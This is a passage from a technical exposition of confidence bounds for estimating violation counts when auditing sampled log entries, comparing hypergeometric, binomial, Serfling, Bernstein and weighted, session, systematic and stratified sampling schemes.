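Uhlmann (1966), in *Vergleich der hypergeometrischen mit der Binomial-Verteilung*, reached the same comparison by another route, which doesn't use independent variables. He kept the violation rate and the sample size fixed and let the log grow. According to Dudley's exposition, the chance of finding k violations or fewer then rises steadily towards the binomial value, provided that k is at least one below the expected count. Doubling the log to 20,000 entries with 200 violations, for example, raises the 11.7% to 12.0%. (Dudley also warns that a different theorem in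 Uhlmann's paper is wrong. It does not affect this one.)

Uhlmann's thresholds match those from Hoeffding's theorem, and details of the proof locate more precisely where the binomial probability overtakes the probability without replacement. Suppose an auditor samples 500 entries from a log of 10,000 that contains K violations, and wants the chance of finding five or fewer. The general theorem guarantees that the binomial probability is at least as large as the probability without replacement once K reaches 120, where the expected count is six. A proposition that Dudley proves along the way guarantees this from K = 102. At K = 100, the probability is slightly higher without replacement (61.605%) than with it (61.596%).

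### A lower limit that fails slightly

An auditor may also want a lower limit on K, for instance to refute a developer's claim that violations are extremely rare. The method is the same but uses the opposite tail, so the auditor rejects every K that gives at most a 5% chance of finding at least as many violations as the sample contains.

If an auditor reads n = 51 randomly chosen entries from a log of N = 1,000 that contains one violation, the chance of finding it is 51/1,000, or 5.1%. The binomial formula gives 1 − 0.999^51, or 4.97%. Because this is below 5%, the binomial method rejects K = 1 (one violation in the log) whenever the violation is found, and the auditor reports with 95% confidence that the log contains at least two. This false report occurs 5.1% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that the confidence level allows. The exact method avoids the error because it uses the correct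 5.1%, which is too high to reject K = 1.

The comparison theorem allows this because the threshold of one is only 0.949 above the expected count of 0.051. Ai and Pelekis show that a lone violation is the extreme case in a related sense. If the log is at least eight times as long as the sample, the count reaches its expected value with probability at least n/N, and a log with one violation has exactly that probability. They describe a smuggler who sends couriers across a border where officials stop a fixed number at random. Giving the whole load to one courier maximises the chance that more than the expected amount gets through.

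A 95% binomial lower limit is wrong at most 5.13% of the time. The binomial method can wrongly reject the true K more than 5% of the time only if its threshold is less than one above the expected count. Ai and Pelekis quote a theorem by Greenberg and Mohri that a binomial count with a mean above one equals or exceeds that mean with probability at least 1/4. If the expected count is more than one, the binomial tail at such a threshold is therefore at least 25%, and the method would not reject K. If the expected count is one or less, the threshold must be a single violation. The method then rejects K only if the binomial chance of finding at least one violation is 5% or less, which requires an expected count of at most −ln 0.95, or 0.0513. The exact chance of finding any violation is never larger than the expected count, so it is at most 5.13%.

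A shortfall of 0.13 percentage points will rarely change a decision, but it means the binomial lower limit is not guaranteed at 95% under sampling without replacement. Using the exact limit instead requires nothing extra.

### Why upper limits on rare violations escape

An upper limit could fail in the same way only if the binomial method rejected the true K after a count greater than the expected count minus one. Counting clean entries instead of violations shows that this doesn't happen. With replacement, the number of clean entries is also binomial, and Greenberg and Mohri's theorem applies to it as long as the share of clean entries in the log exceeds 1/n. The clean count is then at or above its mean, and the violation count at or below its mean, at least a quarter of the time.

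The binomial chance of a violation count at or below its mean is at least 25%. The binomial lower tail at any count greater than the mean minus one is also at least 25%, because it includes every count up to the mean. An auditor working at 95% confidence therefore never rejects K on such a count. Rejections occur only at counts at least one below the mean, where the exact tail is no larger than the binomial one. Binomial upper limits are thus valid at every confidence level above 75%, and with 500 entries the only requirement is a violation rate below 99.8%.

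The counterexample also holds with violations and clean entries swapped. If 999 of 1,000 entries are violations and the auditor reads 51, the binomial method rejects K = 999 if the auditor finds the one clean entry, which again happens 5.1% of the time.

*On the probability that a discrete IFR random variable exceeds its mean* (Ai, Karagiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar lower bound for the hypergeometric distribution itself. The count exceeds its mean with probability at least 1/6 if Kn/N and (N − K)(N − n)/N are both at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. In the counterexample, Kn/N is only 0.051.

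### Choosing between the limits

The table compares 95% upper limits on K for a sample of 500 entries from a log of 10,000. "Swapped binomial" means the binomial distribution with K trials and probability n/N, as in the shortcut for clean samples.

| Method | No violations found | Five found |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's bound | 547 | 647 |
| Relative-entropy bound | 59 | 250 |
| Binomial | 59 | 209 |
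| Swapped binomial | 58 | 207 |
| Exact hypergeometric | 58 | 206 |

George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, prefers simple tail bounds because users can rearrange them into confidence intervals and sample sizes. For x violations found, the one-sided 95% limit from Hoeffding's bound is

N × (x/n + √(ln 20 / (2n))).

The second term is the same for every count, which is why Hoeffding's limit allows 547 violations even when the sample contains none. When 1% of the sampled entries are violations, the exact limit is 206, and an auditor using Hoeffding's formula would need a sample of about 13,300 entries to match it, more than the log contains. The relative-entropy bound is much tighter. For a sample with no violations, it reduces to (1 − p)^n, the same as the binomial calculation.

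Mannalath and colleagues argue that exact sums are practical even for large N, where difficulty of computation is the usual reason for using tail bounds instead. They study quantum key distribution, in which two parties create a secret key from light signals and compare a random part of their data to bound the errors in the rest. Existing software can do the exact calculation for one of their examples, which has 100,000 items, a sample of 10,000 and an allowed error probability of one in a billion. In simulations of one protocol, exact limits reduced the smallest usable block of data by more than 40% compared with an earlier tail bound. A new closed formula based on the relative-entropy bound reduced it by more than 16%. Numerical error in the calculation must be well below the allowed error probability, which is a concern at one in a billion but hardly at 5%.

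For a yes-or-no rule, a known N and a sample size fixed beforehand, the auditor should use the exact hypergeometric limit, which can be computed with a standard statistical function and a search over K. The one-sided version is optimal, as Mannalath and colleagues note. Two-sided intervals can be longer than necessary when they allow 2.5% error on each side. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, construct exact intervals with the smallest possible average size and provide them in the R package hyperMCI. An auditor who needs every interval to have the same width can use the algorithm in *Shortest fixed-width confidence intervals for a bounded parameter* (2025).

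The binomial upper limit is the better choice when the auditor doesn't know the log's exact length, N, because it bounds the violation rate without using N. The rule of three is adequate for a sample with no violations when no computer is available. Hoeffding's bound is useful for rough planning. The hypergeometric formula doesn't apply to severity scores, but the auditor can use the relative-entropy bound if the scores lie between known limits.

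## Proofs and simulations of bounds that use the length of the log

For severity scores between 0 and 1, an auditor still needs tail bounds, and the formulas so far ignore the log's length, N. With Hoeffding's bound, the 95% upper limit on the log's mean score is the sample mean plus √(ln 20 / (2n)). This margin is 0.0122 for n = 10,000, so an auditor using the bound after reading all 10,000 entries of a log would still have to allow for an error of 122 in the total score, even though adding the scores gives the exact total.

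### Serfling's bound

Serfling's proof from 1974, which Bardenet and Maillard restate, follows the mean of the unread entries as the auditor reads. Call this mean m_k after k draws, so that m₀ is μ, the mean of the whole log. The next draw is equally likely to be any unread entry, so its expected value is the current unread mean. Removing the kth drawn value, X_k, changes that mean by

m_k − m_(k−1) = (m_(k−1) − X_k) / (N − k).

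In the running example, a violation on the first draw lowers the violation rate among unread entries from 1% to 99/9,999, and a clean entry raises it to 100/9,999. The fall is 99 times as large as the rise but 99 times less likely, so the average change is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The read and unread entries together always add up to Nμ. The error of the sample mean therefore follows from the error of the unread mean:

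S/n − μ = ((N − n)/n) × (μ − m_n).

Given the earlier draws, each change in the unread mean averages zero and lies in an interval of length (b − a)/(N − k), where a and b are the smallest and largest values in the log. The lemma behind Hoeffding's bound applies to each change in turn. Multiplying the results for all n draws gives

E[e^(λ(S − nμ))] ≤ exp((λ²(b − a)²/8) × Q),

where Q is the sum of ((N − n)/(N − k))² for k from 1 to n.

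If the draws were independent, each would contribute 1 to Q, so Q would be n. Without replacement, only the last draw contributes 1. With 500 draws from 10,000 entries, the first contributes about 0.90, because drawing a high score early leaves lower scores for the rest of the sample.

The factor 1 − (n − 1)/N comes from simplifying Q. Set aside the last term, which is 1. The other terms are (N − n)² times the sum of 1/j² for j from N − n + 1 to N − 1, and Serfling showed that this sum is at most (n − 1)/((N − n)N). So

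Q ≤ 1 + (N − n)(n − 1)/N = n(1 − (n − 1)/N).

Very little is lost in this step. For 500 draws, Q is 475.049 and the simpler formula gives 475.050. The Chernoff method then yields Serfling's bound:

P(S/n − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε² / ((1 − (n − 1)/N)(b − a)²)).

### Reading more than half the log

When n = N, Serfling's factor is 1/N and not zero, which leaves a margin of about 1.2 entries after a complete reading. Bardenet and Maillard remove this flaw by running a martingale backwards from the end of the log. For zeros and ones, George reaches the same formula more simply. The N − n unread entries are also a uniform sample without replacement, and an error in their mean fixes the error in the mean of the read entries. Applying Serfling's bound to the unread part and translating back replaces his factor with

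(1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n).

This is smaller than Serfling's factor exactly when n > N/2. If ρ is the smaller of the two factors, the 95% margin for scores between 0 and 1 is √(ρ ln 20 / (2n)). At n = 9,000 the refinement reduces Serfling's margin by less than 0.1%, so it matters only when very few entries remain unread.

George compares Hoeffding's bound, Serfling's bound, and each of these applied to the unread entries. Her rule is to use Serfling's bound until half the log has been read, and Serfling's bound on the unread entries after that. She also shows that if Hoeffding's bound requires n₀ entries for a given margin, the bounds that use the log's length N require about n₀N/(N + n₀). For a one-sided margin of one percentage point, n₀ is 14,979, which is more entries than the running example contains. Using N reduces this to 5,997. In a log of ten million entries, the same margin requires 14,957,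 only 22 fewer than n₀.

### Adding the variance

Serfling's bound takes the length of the log into account, but like Hoeffding's, it uses only the range of the values. Mannalath and colleagues point out that when the sampling fraction is small, Serfling's bound essentially reduces to Hoeffding's, so the relative-entropy bound must be tighter than Serfling's. In the running example, five violations in 500 entries give an upper limit of 633 with Serfling's bound, 647 with Hoeffding's and 250 with the relative-entropy bound.

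The relative-entropy bound keeps its advantage surprisingly long. Suppose the auditor has read 9,000 entries and found 90 violations. The refined Serfling bound gives an upper limit of 140 violations in the whole log, while the relative-entropy bound gives 127, even though it still doesn't use the log's length, N. George's method of treating the unread entries as the sample also works with relative entropy, and it lowers the limit to 109.

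Bardenet and Maillard's Bernstein version uses both N and the variance σ² of the log. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

S/n − μ ≤ σ√(2ρ ln(1/δ)/n) + κ(b − a) ln(1/δ)/n,

where κ lies between 4/3 and about 2.05, depending on the sampling fraction. The failure probability is 2δ because two things can go wrong. Besides the error of the mean itself, the variance of the unread entries changes during the reading. If the first draws happen to lie near the mean, the remaining entries are more spread out than the log as a whole, and the proof needs a separate limit on this drift.

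An auditor rarely knows σ, so Bardenet and Maillard also give a version of their bound that uses the sample's standard deviation instead. The comparison theorem covers only sums, so their proof bounds the error of this estimate separately.

1. Take the squared distance of every score from the true mean μ. These squares are fixed numbers attached to the entries, so the comparison theorem does apply to their sum. A known bound for independent draws then limits how far the average square can fall below σ².

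2. The auditor doesn't know μ and measures distances from the sample mean instead. This lowers the average square by exactly (S/n − μ)², which the refined Serfling bound controls in both directions.

3. Adding up the failure probabilities for these steps and for the Bernstein bound gives 5δ. The constant κ rises to 7/3 + 3/√2, or about 4.45.

The table gives one-sided 95% margins in percentage points for N = 10,000 and values between 0 and 1. The last two columns use the running example's variance of 0.0099 for both the log and the sample.

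| Entries read | Hoeffding | Refined Serfling | Bernstein with N, σ known | Bernstein with N, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.47 | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.42 |
| 5,000 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 9,000 | 1.29 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

At 500 entries, having to estimate the variance cancels the benefit of using it, and the margin is slightly wider than Serfling's. Most of the margin comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on the sampled values. Even if all 500 entries are clean, so that the estimated standard deviation is zero, the margin is still 4.1 points. Bardenet and Maillard conjecture that a more difficult proof could tighten their bound on the standard deviation, because their use of the comparison theorem ignores N at that step.

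### Bardenet and Maillard's simulation

To see how loose the bounds are, Bardenet and Maillard generated four populations of 10,000 values each. One came from a bell curve, one came from a heavily skewed log-normal distribution, and two contained only zeros and ones, with 10% ones in one and 50% in the other. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 samples without replacement and counted how often the sample mean exceeded the population mean by at least 0.01.

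The Bernstein bounds were tighter than the range-only bounds in the first three populations. In the population with 50% ones, where the variance is largest, Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds coincided, and the refined Serfling bound was slightly better than the Bernstein bound that uses N. Bardenet and Maillard say the Hoeffding and refined Serfling bounds stay close to each other until half the population has been read.

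Calculating the probabilities directly for the two populations of zeros and ones shows how far the bounds are from the true values. The table gives the probability of an error of at least 0.01 when n = 5,000. For the Bernstein bound with N, it uses the δ that makes the bound smallest.

| Share of ones | Hoeffding | Refined Serfling | Bernstein | Bernstein with N | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
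| 10% | 37% | 14% | 6.9% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 37% | 14% | 37% | 18% | 2.4% |

Even the best bound is about 30 times the true probability in the first row and six times in the second. The simulation can't measure the first ratio well, because an event with a probability of 0.05% usually doesn't occur in 1,000 samples. For the bell curve, the true probability at n = 5,000 is about 16%, but both range-only bounds exceed 95%. A few extreme values determine the curve's range but hardly affect its mean.

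In a second simulation, with a million values in each population, Bardenet and Maillard found that estimating the variance loosened the bound only slightly. This is consistent with the poor result at 500 entries, because the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the first only in proportion to 1/√n, so estimating the variance matters less in large samples.

### Sharper bounds for zeros and ones

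Greene and Wellner asked whether Serfling's factor could be replaced by 1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1), the exact finite-population correction. Nobody had proved that it could when they wrote, and the numerical gain would be tiny. For populations of zeros and ones, they obtained related results that also use the variance.

One of their proofs starts from Vatutin and Mikhailov's result that a hypergeometric count has the same distribution as a sum of independent yes/no variables. A classical bound for independent variables, due to Bennett, then applies with the true variance of the count. A slightly weaker form is easy to compare with Bernstein's bound:

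P(S/n − p > ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2σ²(N − n)/(N − 1) + (2/3)ε)).

This is Bernstein's bound with the finite-population correction applied to the variance. Greene and Wellner state it for samples no larger than K or N − K, which excludes the running example. Swapping K and n doesn't change the distribution of the count, and it brings the example within range and gives the same bound.

The Bennett form bounds the chance of finding 15 or more violations there at 0.12%, compared with 0.14% from relative entropy and a true value of 0.012%. It does worse on the upper limit for violations in the whole log, which is the limit an auditor usually wants. After five violations in a sample of 500 entries, the Bennett form allows up to 301 violations in the log, while relative entropy allows up to 250.

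A second theorem has the factor 1 − n/N in the exponent, which is smaller than the conjectured factor. It applies only when the log contains more violations than the sample has entries, so it doesn't cover audits for rare violations. In Greene and Wellner's plots for N = 2,001 and n = 100, its bound was tighter than the Bennett form at a violation rate of 25% and about equal to it at 10%.

Greene and Wellner also adapt an algorithm of Kemperman's to convert severity scores into zeros and ones. It moves through the log, pushing neighbouring scores apart until one reaches 0 or 1, while keeping their sum the same. Scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 become 1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 after the first step, then 1, 0, 0.7 and 0.3, and finally 1, 0, 0 and 1. The algorithm rounds any fraction left at the end up to 1. The expected value of every increasing convex function of the sample sum is at least as large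 for the new log as for the original, so Chernoff-type bounds for the new log also hold for the original scores, with a small correction for the rounding. Exact hypergeometric limits do not carry over in this way.

The conversion gives a looser bound than necessary when scores lie well inside the range. Greene and Wellner tested it on 500 evenly spaced values, whose variance is about 1/12 after rescaling to the interval from 0 to 1, compared with 1/4 for the matching population of zeros and ones. Serfling's bound was tighter than the converted one, and Bardenet and Maillard's Bernstein bound was the tightest.

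### An interval that gives later draws more weight

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas start from the same martingale but replace the sample mean with another estimate of μ. Before the ith draw, N − i + 1 entries are unread and the auditor knows the sum of the values already read. Adding that sum, divided by N − i + 1, to the value X_i gives a number whose expected value is μ × N/(N − i + 1). The estimate adds up these numbers over all n draws and divides by

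W = N/N + N/(N − 1) + … + N/(N − n + 1).

For scores between 0 and 1, the one-sided 95% margin is √(n ln 20 / 2) / W, where n is the number of draws and W is the sum of their weights. The first draw has weight 1, and the 5,001st draw from a log of 10,000 has weight 2 because only half the log remains. If every draw had weight 1, W would equal n and this would be Hoeffding's margin.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call the gain negligible when n is of the order of √N and substantial when n is a fixed share of N. In a log of 10,000 entries, √N is 100, and after 100 draws W is about 100.5, which shortens the margin by half a percent. The margins after 500, 5,000 and 9,000 draws are 5.34, 1.25 and 0.50 percentage points. The new interval is always tighter than Hoeffding's but no tighter than the refined Serfling bound, because it multiplies Hoeffding's margin by about x/(−ln(1 − x)), where x is the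 sampling fraction. This factor is never smaller than √(1 − x), the approximate factor in the refined bound.

Their second fixed-size interval adapts to the variance and is far more useful. The auditor shuffles the sample and compares each score with the average of the scores before it. Each entry's weight depends only on earlier entries, so the proof needs no separate bound on the sample variance and avoids the fivefold failure probability.

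If the violations in the running example are spread evenly through the shuffled sample, the adaptive interval's margins are about 1.5 points at 500 entries, 0.3 at 5,000 and 0.1 at 9,000. Bardenet and Maillard's version with estimated variance gives 5.42, 0.71 and 0.33. At 500 entries, the adaptive interval's upper limit is about 255 violations, close to the 250 from the relative entropy bound. For severity scores that cluster around a middle value, the adaptive interval can be much tighter than the relative entropy bound, which uses only the mean. However, reshuffling the same entries changes the adaptive limit slightly, so the auditor must shuffle once and keep the result.

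### Medians, standard deviations and absolute deviations

An auditor may want to know the median severity, or the share of entries above every possible threshold. Sambale and Sinulis (2020), in *Concentration inequalities on the multislice and for sampling without replacement*, prove a bound for any statistic that ignores the order of the sample and changes by at most c when one sampled value changes:

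P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (4(1 − n/N)c²n)).

The sample mean is one such statistic, with c = (b − a)/n. For the mean, the result is Serfling's bound with a weaker constant, which makes the margin about 2.8 times as wide, or 15 percentage points at n = 500.

The same method applies to the gap between the share of sampled scores at or below a threshold and the corresponding share in the log, taken at the threshold where the gap is largest. When 500 entries are sampled from a log of 10,000, this largest gap is within 17 percentage points of its expected value with 95% probability. The auditor must still bound the expected value. By the comparison theorem, it is no larger than it would be with independent draws.

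Sambale and Sinulis also bound the sample standard deviation. Their margin at n = 500 is more than 0.25 for scores between 0 and 1, whose standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. These results show that the correction 1 − n/N applies to statistics other than the mean, but the constants are too large for the bounds to be useful with a sample of this size.

Other work replaces the range with a different summary of the log. Ai, Kuželka and Pelekis (2025), in *Concentration inequalities for the sum in sampling without replacement*, use the sum of the absolute deviations from the mean, which they call 2α. They compare the log with an extreme one in which two entries carry all the deviation, one above the mean and one below. For 0 < t < α, this gives

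P(S − nμ ≥ t) ≤ 1 − min(1, t/(α − t)) × (1 − 2n(N − n)/(N(N − 1))).

In the running example, α is 99. The bound on the chance of finding 15 or more violations is 90%, and no choice of t brings it below 9.5%, so it cannot support a 95% limit at this sampling fraction. The bound is meant for cases where only the absolute deviation is known.

For such a case, with N = 100 and α = 1, Ai and colleagues find that their bound is much tighter than Bardenet and Maillard's two bounds when those use worst-case values of the range and variance. They set the worst-case variance at 2α², although it cannot exceed 2α²/N. Correcting the variance doesn't change the ranking for a sample of 50 and an error of 0.01, where their bound is 51% and the corrected Bernstein bound is still above 89%. An auditor who scores entries on a fixed scale knows the range beforehand but seldom knows the absolute deviation, so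 the bounds based on range or estimated variance suit this task better.

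## Proofs and counterexamples for other ways of drawing the sample

All the bounds so far assume that every set of n entries is equally likely to be the sample. Auditors often have reasons to draw differently. They may want to read suspicious entries more often, or to read whole sessions because a single tool call makes little sense without its context. Sometimes the logging software keeps only a share of the entries. Hoeffding's comparison covers only uniform draws, so extending it to any of these schemes requires a new proof, and for some of them it is false.

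### Drawing riskier entries more often

Suppose a model gives every entry a risk score, and the auditor turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The auditor draws an entry with probability equal to its weight, removes it, rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 again, and repeats. Statisticians call this successive sampling. Ben-Hamou and colleagues compare it with n weighted draws with replacement.

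Their first theorem has a condition: an entry with a larger weight than another must have a value at least as large. Let X be the sum of the values drawn without replacement and Y the sum with replacement. Under the condition,

E[f(X)] ≤ E[f(Y)]

for every convex function f that never decreases. The exponentials in the Chernoff method qualify when λ is positive, so upper-tail bounds for independent draws carry over. The proof reuses the coupling that skips repeats. Given the set of distinct entries, the first draw is now more likely to be one of the heavier ones, which have the larger values. Its expected value is therefore at least the set's average, where uniform weights made the two equal.

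The theorem fails without the condition. One counterexample is a log of two entries with weights 0.9 and 0.1, in which only the lighter entry is a violation. Two draws without replacement always include the violation because they cover the whole log, while two draws with replacement include it 19% of the time. The relative-entropy bound for independent draws puts the chance of finding at least one violation at no more than 36%, so the bound fails here for draws without replacement.

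In a log of zeros and ones, the condition requires every violation to have at least as much weight as every clean entry, so it fails if the risk model rates even one violation below a clean entry. A model that met the condition would sort the log perfectly, and the auditor could find every violation by reading from the top of the list until the violations stopped.

Even a perfect model would not help with an upper limit on K, which requires a bound on the chance of finding too few violations. Suppose the entry with weight 0.9 is the violation, so that the condition holds. Two draws without replacement always find exactly one violation, so the chance of finding one or fewer is 100%. With replacement, both draws land on the violation 81% of the time, so that chance is only 19%. Lower-tail bounds would transfer if no violation outweighed any clean entry, but a risk score is meant to give violations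 more weight.

For arbitrary unequal weights, Ben-Hamou and colleagues prove a sub-Gaussian bound, meaning that the tail probability falls at least as fast as a bell curve's:

P(X − E[X] > t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2v)), with v at most 4Δ²n,

where Δ is the range of the values. The same bound holds for the lower tail. Hoeffding's bound in this form has v = Δ²n/4, so the new margin is four times as wide. For 500 entries with values between 0 and 1, it is 21.9 percentage points instead of 5.47. A second expression for v shrinks as the auditor nears the end of the log, but if the heaviest entry has twice the weight of the lightest, it becomes the smaller one only after about 91% of the log.

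Negative association doesn't solve the problem in general, because it can fail under successive sampling. *A Counterexample to a Correlation Inequality in Finite Sampling* (Alexander, 1989) shows that under this method, including one entry can make including another more likely.

### Inclusion probabilities and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator

To correct the violation rate of a sample that favours risky entries, the auditor needs each entry's inclusion probability, which is not its weight multiplied by the number of draws. With three entries of weight 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two successive draws include them with probabilities of about 92%, 78% and 29%, whereas doubling the weights would give 120%, 60% and 20%. Yu (2012), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proves that inclusion probabilities are always more uniform than the drawing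 probabilities (here, the weights) and become more uniform as the sample grows.

Let entry i have inclusion probability π_i. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of K sums 1/π_i over the violations in the sample. A violation with a 5% chance of inclusion counts as 20, for itself and 19 others that the auditor presumably missed. If no π_i is zero, the estimator is unbiased, because each violation in the log contributes 1/π_i with probability π_i and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is 1.

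Small inclusion probabilities make the estimate vary widely. Suppose a risk model labels 1,000 entries of the running example as high-risk and the other 9,000 as low-risk, and that 80 of the 100 violations are in the high-risk group. The auditor draws 400 high-risk and 100 low-risk entries, each uniformly without replacement, so a high-risk violation counts as 2.5 and a low-risk violation as 90. This sample contains 32 violations on average, compared with five in a uniform sample of 500. But 80% of the time it contains no low-risk violations, and the estimate is around 80. Each low-risk violation in the sample adds 90 to the estimate.

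The estimate has a standard deviation of 43.4 violations, the same as for a uniform sample of 500. The table shows other ways to divide the reading.

| High-risk entries read | Low-risk entries read | Violations found on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 5.0 | 42.2 |
| 195 | 305 | 16.3 | 29.5 |
| 250 | 250 | 20.6 | 30.3 |
| 400 | 100 | 32.2 | 43.4 |

Of the four divisions, the one that finds the most violations is the worst for estimating how many there are. The best division for estimating puts more than half the reading into the group that looks safe.

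Tail bounds suffer more than the standard deviation does. *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) gives a bound for fixed-size designs whose inclusions are negatively associated, and remain so after conditioning on whether some of the entries are in the sample. The designs in the table qualify. Let M be the largest ratio of an entry's value to its inclusion probability. The chance that the estimated total exceeds the true total by Nε or more is at most

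exp(−N²ε² / (8nM²)).

Reversing the signs of the values gives the same bound for an estimate that is too low. The auditor doesn't know which entries are violations, so must take M = 1/π for the entry least likely to be sampled. In a uniform sample of 500, M is 20 and the 95% margin is 2,189 violations. In a sample of 400 high-risk and 100 low-risk entries, M is 90 and the margin is 9,852, which is nearly the size of the whole log.

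An auditor who samples two groups separately can get a much tighter limit by calculating an exact hypergeometric limit for each group and adding the two. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each group keeps the total chance of error within 5%. If the sample contains 32 high-risk violations and no low-risk ones, the limits are 104 for the high-risk group and 324 for the low-risk group, or 428 in total. This is still about twice the limit of 206 from a uniform sample with five violations. Three quarters of the total comes from the 9,000 low-risk entries, of which the auditor read only 100.

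### Designs with tail bounds for unequal probabilities

When every entry has its own risk score, there are no large groups to treat separately. The auditor can instead choose all the inclusion probabilities first, then use a procedure that gives each entry exactly its chosen probability. One such procedure is the pivotal method of Deville and Tillé, which selects the sample through a series of contests between two entries. Foster and Hart (2024) prove tail bounds for this method in *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement*.

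1. If the two probabilities add up to less than 1, the winner takes both and the loser drops out. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the winner goes on with 0.5 and the loser with 0. The first entry wins 60% of the time, which keeps its average at 0.3.

2. If they add up to 1 or more, the winner rises to 1 and enters the sample, while the loser keeps the remainder. With 0.8 and 0.6, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0.4. The first entry wins two thirds of the time, which keeps its average at 0.8.

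3. The contests continue until every probability is 0 or 1.

These rules make each entry's probability a martingale. If entries join the contests in a consistent order, we can group the steps into at most n rounds. In each of these rounds, the combined probability of any set of entries changes by at most 1. Martingale inequalities then bound how far a set's share of the sample departs from its share of the weight.

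Foster and Hart bound the chance that a group of entries with one fifth of the weight makes up more than a third of a sample of 100. The bound is 0.77% for independent weighted draws. For the ordered pivotal method, it is 2.1% if the group may contain any number of entries, 0.97% if it has at most 100, and 0.29% if it has at most 50. Removing entries after each draw therefore improves the bound only when a group consists of a few entries with large inclusion probabilities. A simpler version of the bound, which holds for every group, is exp(−(8/9)nδ²) for a sample of n entries and an error of δ. It makes the margin 1.5 times Hoeffding's, or 8.2 percentage points for a sample of 500.

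These margins apply to the violations' share of the weight, and small probabilities become a problem again when that share is converted into a number of violations. If the least likely entry has a 1-in-90 chance of inclusion and a sample of 500 contains no violations, the simpler version still allows for about 3,700 in the log.

In rejective sampling, the auditor keeps or skips each entry independently, giving each its own starting probability, and starts again unless the sample has exactly the intended size. If every starting probability is 5%, about one attempt in 55 gives exactly 500 entries. *Sharp exponential inequalities in survey sampling* (2016) uses negative association to prove the tail bounds that hold for independent inclusion, up to a factor of 2. The paper calls these bounds rather loose because fixing the sample size can make the true variance much smaller, and it also derives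 bounds that use this variance. The starting probabilities are again not the inclusion probabilities. Yu shows that, for the same drawing probabilities, rejective sampling gives even more uniform inclusion probabilities than successive sampling.

The auditor can also draw with replacement. The terms of the weighted estimate are then independent, and the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds apply for any weights, with a range set by the smallest drawing probability. *To replace or not to replace in finite population sampling* (Naiman and Torcaso, 2016) shows that for some unequal probabilities this even gives a smaller variance than drawing without replacement. In the family of schemes it studies, where the chance of drawing any given pair is a linear function of the two drawing probabilities, drawing without replacement is at least as good if the two smallest drawing probabilities add up to at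 least (3N − 2)/(2N(N − 1)). In a long log, this condition requires those two probabilities to average at least about three quarters of 1/N. Risk weights that differ by a factor of ten or more will usually violate it.

### Reading whole sessions

In the running example, an auditor can instead draw 20 of the 400 sessions and read every entry in them, which is still 500 entries. Each entry still has a 5% inclusion probability, and the sample violation rate is still unbiased.

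The errors can be far larger, however. If the 100 violations fill four sessions, 20 random sessions miss all four with probability

(380/400) × (379/399) × (378/398) × (377/397) ≈ 0.81.

An auditor who draws 500 entries singly has about a 0.006 chance of missing every violation. An auditor who reads 20 clean sessions and treats them as 500 single draws will report at most 58 violations, with a claimed confidence of 95%. In this log, that report is wrong at least 81% of the time. The standard deviation of the estimate of K is 217 when sampling sessions and 43 when sampling single entries.

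The bounds remain valid if the auditor uses sessions as the units and counts each session that contains at least one violation. There are then N = 400 units and n = 20 draws. If all 20 sampled sessions are clean, the exact hypergeometric limit is 54 sessions with violations. Each of these could contain up to 25 violations, so the limit on violations is 1,350.

The auditor can also score each session, for example by the share of its entries that are violations. The relative-entropy bound applies to these shares as it does to severity scores. For 20 clean sessions, solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 13.9% of the entries, or 1,391 violations. If the sessions differ in length, the auditor divides each session's violations by the length of the longest session, so one very long session can make the bound useless for the whole log.

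Sampling whole sessions can also be better than sampling single entries. If the 100 violations lie in 100 different sessions, a sample of 20 sessions misses all of them only 0.27% of the time, less often than a sample of 500 single entries. The standard deviation of the estimate is also smaller, at 38. But an auditor who has read 20 clean sessions cannot tell which kind of log this is, so the limit has to cover both.

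### Reading every tenth entry

Systematic sampling means reading entries at a fixed interval from a random starting point. With an interval of ten, an auditor picks a number from 1 to 10 at random, then reads that entry and every tenth one after it. Each entry has a 10% chance of inclusion, so the sample rate is unbiased too.

Suppose an agent repeats a cycle of ten steps and deletes temporary files at the seventh step. In 100 of the 1,000 cycles, the deletion is a violation. If the auditor starts at 7, the sample contains all 100 violations and the estimate of K is 1,000. From any of the other nine starting points, the sample contains none, so the auditor misses every violation 90% of the time. A uniform sample of 1,000 entries would miss them all about one time in 40,000.

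Only ten samples are possible under this scheme, so the auditor has in effect drawn one unit out of ten, and bounds for 1,000 independent draws don't apply. An auditor who used the exact limit for a uniform sample would report at most 28 violations in the log after finding none in the sample, and would be wrong 90% of the time in this log.

Shuffling the log before taking every tenth entry gives uniform sampling without replacement. An auditor who wants the sample spread evenly over time can instead draw one random entry from each successive block of ten. In the log with the ten-step cycle, this second method misses every violation with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

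### Sampling within strata

Drawing from blocks of ten is stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the log into groups called strata and draws a separate uniform sample from each. The auditor might group actions by tool, user or day. In proportional allocation, the auditor samples the same fraction of every stratum.

Bounds for independent draws also hold under proportional allocation. The violation count in each stratum is hypergeometric, so it has the same distribution as a sum of independent yes/no variables. Draws in different strata are independent, so the total count also has the distribution of such a sum, with n variables whose probabilities average K/N. Hoeffding's 1956 theorem then implies that the total is below the binomial count in the convex order, which is enough for the relative-entropy bound. The theorem also compares the tails directly, so the binomial upper limit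 remains valid at 95% confidence, by the same argument as for a uniform sample.

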